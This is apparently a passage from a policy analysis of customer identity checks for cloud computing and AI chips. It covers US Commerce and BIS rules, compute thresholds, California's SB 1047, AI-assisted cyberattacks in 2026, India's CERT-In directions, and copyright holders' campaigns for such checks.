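The opening section of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) lists three broad purposes: to keep and verify customer records, partly to "facilitate law enforcement requests for such records"; to stop foreigners using American cloud services for hacking; and to safeguard national security. The section does not name catastrophic risk, though the third purpose is broad enough to include it and much else. Providers would have had to prevent outsiders from accessing the records unless the access was consistent with the rule "or lawful", so an agency with an ordinary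 legal power to demand records could have used that power to get these records too.

Nobody has ever had to comply with the rule. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed, not enacted, when it collected the text in March 2025, over a year after publication. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks. There is no sign that it has done so or formally withdrawn the proposal.

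### Export controls take over

In Biden's last week in office, BIS turned to export law, which lets it require a licence before controlled goods or technology go abroad. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights of the most advanced models when developers keep those weights private.

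Customer checks had a small part in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS lists "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter look harder at a buyer, under the heading "Know Your Customer". The rule added a red flag for cloud companies that help train a model with controlled weights for a company based outside a short list of countries. The concern was that the finished weights, being digital, would end up abroad, so the provider would check its customer's nationality before the model had been trained.

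BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, and it never did.

A day after the Diffusion Rule, BIS moved checks further up the supply chain with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package the chips to look into the designers who place the orders. If a designer is not on an approved list, the foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The rule stayed in force after the change of president, and BIS tightened it in 2026 by removing some of the ways a foundry could rebut the presumption.

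Neither rule dealt with the main gap that Egan and Heim had pointed out, that a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had interpreted export law as not covering cloud rental, because the machine stayed where it was. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took this view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014.

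BIS narrowed that position in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if the customer is registered in Singapore and only its ultimate parent is Chinese. The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre bought the chips for European customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Officials decide applications case by case.

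Companies are supposed to use customer checks to find out whether these rules apply to them. BIS requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places. Calder, in Dublin, faces less checking than it would have under the 2024 proposal, because its provider needs little beyond convincing evidence of whether a Chinese company owns it.

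The licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. A Chinese company may therefore rent American chips to recommend videos without a licence, but needs one to train a chatbot or design pathogens on the same chips. The exemption limits the purpose of the rule. It also means that somebody has to establish what the customer is doing with the chips, and neither an ownership check nor the billing data in Egan and Heim's scheme would show this.

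The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The change brought the business of renting out chips under a law that BIS had twice said did not cover it. BIS called the change "a logical extension of existing controls", and in one sense it is, because a ban on selling chips to a customer does little if the customer can rent them instead. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say BIS also makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers. These assertions could matter a good deal to operators who had relied on the old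 reading.

Commerce made the change publicly but quickly. It had taken comments on the cloud proposal in 2021 and 2024, but this time it used an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before comments are invited. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip prior notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get a licence.

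According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS. The Treasury also enforces customer checks on American banks and runs financial sanctions. The officials with the longest experience of widening such checks were therefore available to the rule's writers, though that doesn't prove that anyone copied the banking rules.

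### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

"Significant" compute in the 2026 rule means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips that the listed companies can use. BIS rates chips by TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on, so operations on more precise numbers count for more.

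Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore

989 × 16 = 15,824

and the number of H100s that fit under the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.

A customer crosses the threshold with 759 chips, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With a newer chip rated two and a half times as high, roughly the level of Nvidia's B200, just over 300 are enough. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips improve, and the number of customers who reach it will tend to rise.

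The count covers a single data centre, or several that share work across a network as one unit. Splitting a Chinese customer's work among three connected buildings would therefore not lower the count. Morrison Foerster advises operators with many sites to check whether BIS might add them together.

The 2026 threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low compared with the thresholds proposed for catastrophic risk. It equals 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Running at that speed without a pause, a customer would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report a model. The order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 133 times the 2026 threshold and would take some 100,000 H100s.

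The gap is partly explained by what the two sorts of threshold measure. Biden's figure of 10^26 counts the operations used to train one model, while TPP measures computing capacity, regardless of what the customer does with it or for how long. BIS says it aims to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power suitable for "training or running" advanced models, and running a finished model for many users takes far less equipment than training the next one. A threshold of 759 chips would make little sense if the purpose were only to spot the few training runs that might produce something unprecedented, but it makes more sense as a way to deny a rival's whole AI industry access to American chips.

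### What harms does the 2026 rule list?

In the rule, BIS names the uses of advanced AI that it fears: better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, organised spying and sabotage through computer networks, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

BIS lists weapons of mass destruction first. They are a serious danger, but BIS means a government's arsenal, since it describes everything on the list as a military or intelligence activity that a foreign state might carry out with the help of advanced models. Researchers who argue for compute checks on safety grounds mostly worry about other risks, such as an amateur who gets help with a pathogen or a model that escapes its developers. "Algorithmic theft" presumably means copying the methods of American AI companies, which would hurt their business and the country's lead in AI but would hardly be a catastrophe. The list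 also includes disinformation spread by foreign states.

Politicians who welcomed the rule talked about competition more than safety. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Johnson, by contrast, sees such controls as a sign of growing worry about hacking and the design of biological weapons.

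One way to weigh these readings is to ask whom the checks would miss. If the purpose were to prevent a catastrophe, where a dangerous customer has its headquarters would be one risk factor among several, but under the 2026 rule it almost entirely decides who needs a licence. A company in Ohio or Oslo can rent 50,000 chips without a licence to train a model that worries the biologists who test it, unless the company has a parent in one of the listed places. The 2024 proposal had a similar gap because it exempted accounts owned only by Americans. Both texts fit a government that fears other governments and foreign criminals. As safety rules, they leave out most of the developers closest to building the most capable models.

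Sellers will probably be more cautious than the text requires. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Operators who cannot tell who is behind a customer may find it easiest to turn the customer away, as banks did.

### Checks written for catastrophic harm

The clearest attempt to link compute customer checks to catastrophic risk was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, aimed it at "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

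Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section covered companies that operate large computing clusters, again those capable of 10^20 operations a second. If a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill (more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million), the operator would have to identify the customer, ask for its business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have to keep the records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

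SB 1047 would have required almost the same information as the federal proposal of that January, including credit card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and internet addresses with times of access. But Commerce would have checked every foreigner renting a server because it was looking for hackers, while California would have checked a handful of very large customers, American or foreign, because it was looking for dangerous models. Only the federal proposal would have covered Calder. SB 1047 would also have let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of personal ones, which suits a rule concerned with large organisations but would be little use against a hacker.

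Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought it was too narrow. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised ones could prove as dangerous. This is a fair point about risk, and it is also an argument for wider customer checks. Of the American texts, the vetoed bill had limited those checks most closely to catastrophic risk. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk but contains no customer checks for cloud providers.

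In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework to guard against extreme risks from AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It would have required sellers of large amounts of computing power to vet their customers. A bill followed in December but lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

### How the purposes changed

In the United States, customer checks on compute were first meant for cybersecurity, and catastrophic risk has never been the only purpose of a check that the federal government adopted or formally proposed. Safety was added to a scheme that already existed, so the American order of events doesn't fit one version of the usual worry, that governments will introduce checks for safety and then find other uses for them. Safety was also the first purpose to be dropped when Biden's order was revoked. Export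 control, which Egan and Heim put first in their 2023 argument, is the purpose that reached the operative provisions of statute.

The parallel with FATF is weaker than it may look, because FATF added its purposes to one set of checks, while the American purposes belong to separate texts under different laws. None of these texts required data centres to check who was renting their chips until November 2026. So far, the stated purposes have widened from hacking to large models and then to the military and economic rivalry with China, and the duties have spread from American cloud providers to data centres anywhere that use American chips. There is no evidence either way on the third kind of widening, new uses of the records, because by early December 2026 companies had been collecting them for barely two weeks.

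The change of purpose also does not count as function creep in Koops's sense, because presidents signed the orders in public and BIS announced its new reading of export law along with its reasons. The procedure is the weak point, since the public could comment on the most consequential step only afterwards.

| Instrument | Date | Stated purpose | Who is checked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
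| Executive Order 13984 | January 2021 | Stop foreign hackers using American servers | Foreign customers of American IaaS providers | In place, but no final rule carries it out |
| Executive Order 14110, cloud provisions | October 2023 | Learn of foreign training of large models that could aid hacking | Foreign customers training such models, and foreign customers of resellers | Revoked January 2025 |
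| BIS proposed rule on IaaS | January 2024 | Stop hacking, help law enforcement, protect national security | All foreign IaaS customers; more detail on large training runs | No sign of a final rule or a withdrawal |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Prevent mass casualties and comparable harm | Any customer using enough compute to train a covered model | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Control the spread of advanced chips and model weights | Chip buyers worldwide; foreign cloud customers training controlled models | Never enforced; mostly rescinded November 2026 |
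| BIS foundry due-diligence rule | January 2025 | Keep controlled chips from reaching restricted buyers through foundries | Companies that design advanced chips | In force; tightened November 2026 |
| BIS remote-access rule | November 2026 | Keep companies from China and other embargoed countries from using American chips remotely | Customers of data centres, foundries and chip exporters, above all for ownership; licence above 12,000,000 TPP | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

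## Would the checks be used against ordinary cybercrime?

Governments could extend compute checks to cybercrime more easily than to any other purpose. Cybercrime was the checks' first purpose in the United States, under Trump's 2021 order, and Commerce could still finish the rule to implement that order. The catastrophic-risk purpose also includes cyber offence. Egan and Heim wanted to catch automated cyberattacks, and California's vetoed bill covered the most destructive attacks on infrastructure. An official who wanted to use the checks against ransomware gangs could argue that the same purpose should cover smaller losses.

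### From power grids to stolen bank details

An intruder who steals a bank's customer data and one who shuts down a power grid take much the same steps. Both find a weak point, get in, gain administrator access and spread to other machines. They differ in what they do last, which a company renting out servers cannot see in advance.

Motive does not separate ordinary cybercrime from catastrophic attacks well either. In May 2021, a gang seeking a ransom broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down one of the largest fuel pipelines in the United States for about five days.

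The attack tool ARTEX has had a similar range of victims in 2026. It is an open-source program that uses a large language model to carry out penetration tests, the authorised attacks security staff use to find weaknesses in a system. According to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies, defence firms and lawyers. One campaign took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another began with customers of a cloud backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected accounts. A customer check meant to protect energy companies from ARTEX would look for the same software on the same rented servers as one meant to protect bank customers.

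Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). If one succeeded, governments would probably want a measure they could adopt in weeks, as they did in 2001 when they gave FATF the task of fighting terrorist financing. The unfinished American rule would be readily available.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

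On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine tools such as ARTEX with cheap models that anyone can download, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and it thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Three weeks earlier, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attackers exploiting them, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

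Japan has published the clearest numbers on reports of personal data leaked through unauthorised access. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) shows 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. That is about 10 a day in September and 52 a day in October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) puts the total since April at 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year.

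The number of attacks may have risen less steeply than the number of reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak, and one break-in at a cloud provider can affect many of its clients. The figures are also preliminary. Nippon.com attributes many of the leaks to AI tools, but the regulator's table sorts them by the number of people affected and does not show how the attackers got in.

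On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It published a list of 102 internet addresses with the warning, but named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI described a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News.

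The three governments agree that attacks have increased, but only Japan has published a count, and nobody has shown how much of the increase is due to AI.

### The case for identity checks

If an attacker rented the machine behind an internet address on the FBI's list, the hosting company has a customer record for it, but the record may contain only a throwaway email address and a stolen card number. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, attackers exploit this by renting virtual servers in the United States to make their traffic appear domestic, then abandoning the accounts before anyone can investigate.

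A verified identity would give investigators somewhere to start after the server is gone. It might also deter some people from renting one, since criminals do not want to be connected with their activities, according to The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*. With verified names, a provider could also recognise a customer it had already thrown out. Some US officials have argued that standardised customer data would make threats easier to monitor.

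AI tools strengthen this case in one respect. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. The usual objection to identity checks is that skilled hackers know how to get past them. A foreign intelligence service can invent a convincing American customer, for example, but an amateur who has just downloaded an attack tool may not know how or may not think it worth the trouble.

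### Why industry expected the checks to fail

In December 2022 the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the president, to study how foreign hackers misuse American servers. NSTAC's draft report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), concludes that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. The final version kept the finding, and industry groups have quoted it since.

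The committee heard that the attackers who most worry investigators, such as state-backed groups, could pose as Americans by using hijacked American computers and local telephone numbers and addresses. A rule that applied only to foreigners would give them another reason to do so. Others could rent through foreign resellers, which the planned checks did not clearly cover, or move to uncooperative providers abroad, where American investigators would see less. Demand for stolen identities would grow. According to The Record, the committee also thought the checks could substantially benefit Chinese cloud companies.

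At least one government official who spoke to the committee conceded having no data on whether the checks would be useful. The committee could not find good data on the scale of the abuse either, and its draft describes that scale as poorly understood and poorly documented.

When Commerce proposed its rule in January 2024, the industry repeated these points and added up the costs. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. The Chamber argued that identity checks depend on attackers telling the truth about who and where they are, and that the checks are too slow. It cited the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others, and that the fastest took two minutes. Identity records do not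 stop an attack that fast, though they may help to find the attacker later.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It told Commerce that there was "zero substantial evidence" that the rule would improve security. It also disputed nearly every number in the department's estimate of the cost:

| | Commerce's estimate | The coalition's reply |
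|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least 25 providers, plus an unknown share of about 1,800 resellers | Over 17,000 companies in the closest industry category |
| New accounts to check | 100 to 1,000 a year for each company | Many times more, since nearly 200 million websites are live |
| Cost of one check | 20 minutes and $39 | 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500, from a survey of global banks |
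| Work to run the checks | 330 hours a year for each company | At least a year of engineering and upwards of $1 million to set up, for smaller companies |

The bank figures are a poor guide. Most banks in that survey carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had 500 to 3,000 people working on them. Reviews that slow must mostly concern large clients with complicated ownership, and hardly resemble a sign-up for one cheap server. The $1 million estimate is more relevant, but it comes from a single coalition member with a strong incentive to report a high number. The coalition had a better case that the rule's definitions were too vague to show who was covered, since its own count differed so widely from Commerce's.

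The coalition also argued that the checks would harm innocent customers. People who live under repressive governments use foreign servers to communicate safely, and some would give up the service rather than hand over their names. NSTAC had heard the same concern.

All three groups represent companies that would have to pay for the checks, and their argument from missing evidence is weaker than it sounds. Nobody had tried the checks on American cloud companies, so there could be no American evidence on whether they worked.

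### Watching what customers do

Both the Chamber and the coalition wanted providers to look for abuse instead of collecting identities. In abuse-detection programmes, software compares an account's current activity with its past activity, and specialist staff investigate anything odd. Commerce had offered a version of this in its proposal, under which a provider with an approved programme to deter abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

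The two groups liked the idea but objected to the terms. The Chamber asked for a timetable for decisions, a right of appeal, and at least two years to set up identity checks if Commerce refused. The coalition pointed out that the programme had to take account of suspicious identity documents, which a provider could do only if it was already collecting them.

Suppose an attacker steals the password of Calder Speech, the invented Dublin dictation firm, and uses its servers to probe electricity companies. Even an accurate identity check would point to Calder's directors, who know nothing about the attack. A provider that monitors behaviour may notice that a dictation firm has started probing electricity companies. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud accounts, often dormant ones, so cases like this are probably common.

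The attacks of 2026 are also a reason to favour detection for now. The NCSC says the new tools are noisy and easy to spot, although it warns that later ones may be built for stealth. But nobody has measured how many attacks detection prevents. NSTAC found that small and medium-sized providers often lack detection tools, and recommended the practices because they "should help". Detection also reduces privacy, since a provider looking for abuse has to study its customers' behaviour more closely than Egan and Heim's scheme would have allowed.

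### India has tried it

India adopted similar checks for a wider group of customers in 2022. On 28 April, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued directions to data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends its users' traffic through the provider's servers, so websites cannot see where the user is.

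These companies must record and keep, for at least five years after a customer leaves:

- the customer's verified name, address and contact numbers;
- the email address, internet address and time used to sign up;
- the dates of the service and the internet addresses assigned to the customer;
- the customer's ownership pattern;
- the customer's purpose in hiring the service.

The American proposal would have required keeping records for two years and did not ask ordinary customers for their purpose. CERT-In's rule also has no compute threshold and applies to Indians and foreigners alike, so attackers can't avoid it by posing as locals. Companies that fail to comply risk criminal penalties, including up to a year in prison for those responsible. After protests, CERT-In postponed the duty to verify customers from June to September 2022 and exempted VPNs that companies run for their own staff.

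Many VPN companies promise customers that they keep no records, and several of the best known removed their servers from India, though the large cloud companies stayed. ExpressVPN removed its servers in June 2022, Surfshark and NordVPN did the same, and Proton VPN followed in September. Some still offered Indian internet addresses from servers in other countries, so their customers barely noticed the change, but India lost jurisdiction over the servers. A year later, NSTAC's draft warned of the same result.

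It is unknown whether the directions have reduced crime. CERT-In recorded about 1.40 million incidents in 2021, 1.39 million in 2022, 1.59 million in 2023 and 2.04 million in 2024. The rise does not prove that the checks failed, because the same directions ordered companies to report incidents within six hours, which alone should have raised the count. A more useful figure would be how often a customer file led the police to an attacker, but CERT-In does not appear to have published it. Other governments can therefore learn a good deal from India about the costs of such checks but very little about the benefits.

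### Identity checks by AI developers

AI companies have begun to check identities themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity get help with security work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. It also opened a verification programme for security professionals who use its generally available models.

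Checks by AI developers are better suited to catching hackers than checks on compute, because a developer can see what a user asks the model to do, whereas a cloud provider sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The developer can also limit the check to people who want help with attacks. A request to find a flaw in software looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so it helps to know who is asking.

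When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer's checks on its users could largely replace identity checks on small compute customers. An attacker using such a model needs only an ordinary server to launch the attack from, and the developer already has a more revealing record of the attacker's activity than the server's provider would.

But illegal resellers can buy access under one name and sell it under another, and the NCSC lists them among the attackers' suppliers. Developers also can't check people who download a model and run it themselves. Governments that care about those attackers would see compute checks as an addition to developers' checks. Relying on developers is also risky because they adopted their checks as company policy and can drop or extend them without a public decision. The files they build up would be as useful to the police as a cloud provider's.

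### How many attackers would rent enough chips?

Attackers need to run a model, not train one, and an eight-chip server of Nvidia H100s can run many capable downloadable models. Its total processing performance is

8 × 15,824 = 126,592

which is about 1% of the 12,000,000 that triggers the November 2026 rule. At full speed, the same server would take about 400 years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. An attacker with a smaller model can use a desktop computer or somebody else's hijacked machines. And an attacker who uses a commercial model need not rent any AI chips, since the customer on the cloud company's books is the model's developer.

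Checks limited to very large customers would therefore miss nearly all the attackers of autumn 2026. They could still reveal who is training the next model with strong cyber skills, as Egan and Heim intended, and a government could use the warning to press for safeguards before the model's release. It can no longer do so once the developer has published the model's weights, and withdrawing them later would achieve little, judging by ARTEX. The developer of ARTEX took the original off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Model weights are larger files, but people can copy them just as freely.

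To reach small attackers, a government would have to check everyone who rents a server, as Commerce proposed in 2024 and India already does. Adding cybercrime to the rule's purposes would therefore make many more customers comply, and Calder would again be one of them. The checks would be most likely to catch careless criminals, while the state-backed groups best able to damage a power grid would also be best able to evade them. Governments would then use the rule mostly to investigate fraud, though they had justified it by the danger to power grids.

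So far the agencies that reported the attacks have concentrated on defence. The FBI's December advice was mainly about spotting suspicious network activity, fixing vulnerabilities and preventing unauthorised access, and the NCSC told organisations to get the basics right.

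## Would the checks be used to enforce copyright?

Catching small-time hackers would require checking everyone who rents a server, and those checks would also identify the people who run pirate film sites. Copyright owners have lobbied for such checks in Brussels since 2020 and in Washington since 2021, mostly to fight pirate streaming. They now have a larger complaint, the use of books, films and recordings to train AI. Customer checks are poorly suited to addressing it, because a provider can know exactly who trained a model without knowing what data they used.

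### What the film studios asked for in Washington

Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers listed intellectual property theft among the harms that foreign hackers cause. When the Commerce Department asked for comments that year, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big American film studios, treated the operators of pirate sites as such hackers. It told Commerce that the operators "almost always misrepresent their identity" to hosting companies, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*.

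The MPA wanted providers to verify American customers as well as foreign ones, keep the details accurate for as long as the customer stayed, and close the accounts of customers who did not correct false information. Studios and other outsiders would get a tool for reporting customers they suspected of lying. The MPA also wanted the checks to serve a wider purpose and to cover domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

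In 2022 the MPA turned to the US Trade Representative, asking that a planned agreement with Asian and Pacific countries require hosting companies to check the identity of their business customers. It justified the checks by pointing to malware, data theft and unsafe products, and raised piracy in a separate request. TorrentFreak assumes in *MPA Wants Stricter Online Identity Checks to Catch Pirates* that piracy was still one of the main concerns, which seems right given what the MPA had told Commerce a year earlier. Supporters of a rule may therefore have uses in mind beyond the purposes a government writes into it.

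Commerce's January 2024 proposal gave the studios part of what they wanted. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of cloud services included proxies, content delivery networks (CDNs, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors) and the servers that look up web addresses. All three were on the MPA's list, though nothing shows that its comment was the reason. The proposal still exempted domain registrars and required only foreign customers to prove who they were.

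Copyright owners then asked Commerce to add domain registrars, and the registries that run whole domains such as .com, to its proposal. RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* describes them only as "prominent rightsholders". Ideally, they said, domain companies would have to take down pirate domains as well as identify their customers.

The studios may not need Commerce's agreement to use the checks against copyright infringement. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can get a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court, with no judge involved, ordering an online service to identify a customer accused of infringement. The MPA complained that the names on file were often false. If Commerce finished its rule, more of those names would be accurate, and studios could get them with the same subpoena, because the proposal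 let outsiders see the records wherever other law allowed it. The checks would then help enforce copyright even though no one had added that purpose to the rule. By Koops's test, that would be function creep unless Commerce openly considered such requests first.

American privacy law would do little to prevent this. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, told Commerce that its proposed reports on AI training runs seemed to conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The act bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process, but one exception lets them give such records, though not the contents of a customer's files, to private parties. The act protects Calder Speech, the invented Dublin dictation firm, better against a government department than against a film studio.

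### The European campaign

In Europe the demand is called "know your business customer". Piracy Monitor's *European media industry proposes identity screening to EU* reports that 57 organisations, including the MPA, asked the European Commission in 2020 to make online companies verify the businesses they serve. The Digital Services Act of 2022 met this demand only in part. It requires online marketplaces to verify the traders who sell through them, but puts no similar duty on companies that rent out servers.

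More than 100 rightsholders and media groups asked again in October 2022 for laws against the piracy of live events. The Commission answered in 2023 with a recommendation, which binds nobody. In October 2025 the heads of 36 organisations signed *Urgent Call for EU Legislative Action Against Online Piracy of Live Content* (2025). They included Disney, Sky, Canal+, the Premier League, the Spanish football league LaLiga and a federation of media unions. They made three requests:

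- hosts should remove a pirated live stream within 30 minutes of a complaint;
- courts in every member state should be able to order internet companies to block pirate streams, including by blocking internet addresses;
- intermediaries, "including but not limited to platforms, hosts, VPN, CDN and app stores", should have "robust" policies for knowing their business customers.

The signatories cited a study that found 81% of the illegal live streams detected in Europe in 2024 stayed up after a complaint. They put rightsholders' yearly losses at €2.2 billion in Italy, €1.8 billion in Germany and €1.5 billion in France. TorrentFreak's *IPTV Anti-Piracy Demands Are Bad For ISPs* (2025) objects that such figures estimate what companies would earn in a world without piracy, and that the official French figure is €1.2 billion. Even at the lower figure, piracy is a serious problem for the companies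 concerned, but the figures do not measure how much of it identity checks would prevent.

The signatories gave no detail about the checks, so it is unclear whom they would cover. Calder would count as a business customer of its cloud provider, but most customers of a VPN or an app store are private individuals. TorrentFreak worries that all of them might have to show identity documents. It also expects pirates, who already use fake and stolen documents, to keep using them.

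A streaming pirate has more reason to get around an identity check than the amateur hacker who might be put off by one. The pirate's business may run for months and bring in subscription money, so a stolen identity is a small expense. Pirates can also use a host abroad that doesn't check its customers, and rightsholders seem to expect them to. In the Commission's 2026 review of copyright law, the broadcaster beIN Media France asked for customer checks and for a duty not to help offshore hosts that ignore the rules. The Audiovisual Anti-Piracy Alliance wanted an authority that could designate the internet addresses of such hosts. Piracy Monitor's *2026 review of EC's Copyright Directive* (2026), which collects these submissions, shows how checking customers leads to demands about the providers that refuse to do it.

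Internet companies replied mainly to the demand for blocking, which would cost them more. Google said that Italy's blocking system, Piracy Shield, had hit internet addresses shared by over 42 million domains. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, wanted the Commission to enforce existing law before writing new law. EuroISPA, which represents European internet service providers, agreed and noted that the Commission had found only limited effects from its own 2023 recommendation. All of them would have to pay for new duties, but copyright lawyers have also documented harm to unrelated sites. Wolters Kluwer's *Fighting online piracy in 2025* lists a Spanish payment platform, a supermarket chain and the Royal Spanish Language Academy among the sites that LaLiga's blocking reportedly knocked offline.

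Website blocking also shows how copyright enforcement expands once governments have a system for it. Italy's parliament created Piracy Shield in 2023, and rightsholders used it against pirated live sport. Italy has since extended it to films and television series, despite research showing that it was also blocking websites not involved in piracy. French courts used to direct their blocking orders at internet access providers, but now they also order content delivery networks and VPNs to block sites.

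Rightsholders in Europe have so far had more success with blocking than with customer checks. *EU Copyright Overhaul Risks Forcing VPNs to Police the Internet* (Dantin, 2026), a post on a technology industry lobby's blog, says that the Commission plans to publish its copyright package in the second quarter of 2027 and that EU-wide blocking orders are still under consideration.

### A copyright agency gets access to internet records

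A French case shows how far European judges will let a copyright agency use records that internet companies keep about everyone. French law makes every subscriber responsible for ensuring that nobody uses their connection for piracy. Rightsholders' organisations send the agency, called Hadopi until 2022 and now Arcom, the IP addresses from which people illegally share films and music. Arcom asks the internet provider which subscriber was using an address and sends that person a warning. If the connection is used for piracy again within six months, Arcom sends a second warning by registered letter. If it happens once more within a year, Arcom may refer the case to a prosecutor.

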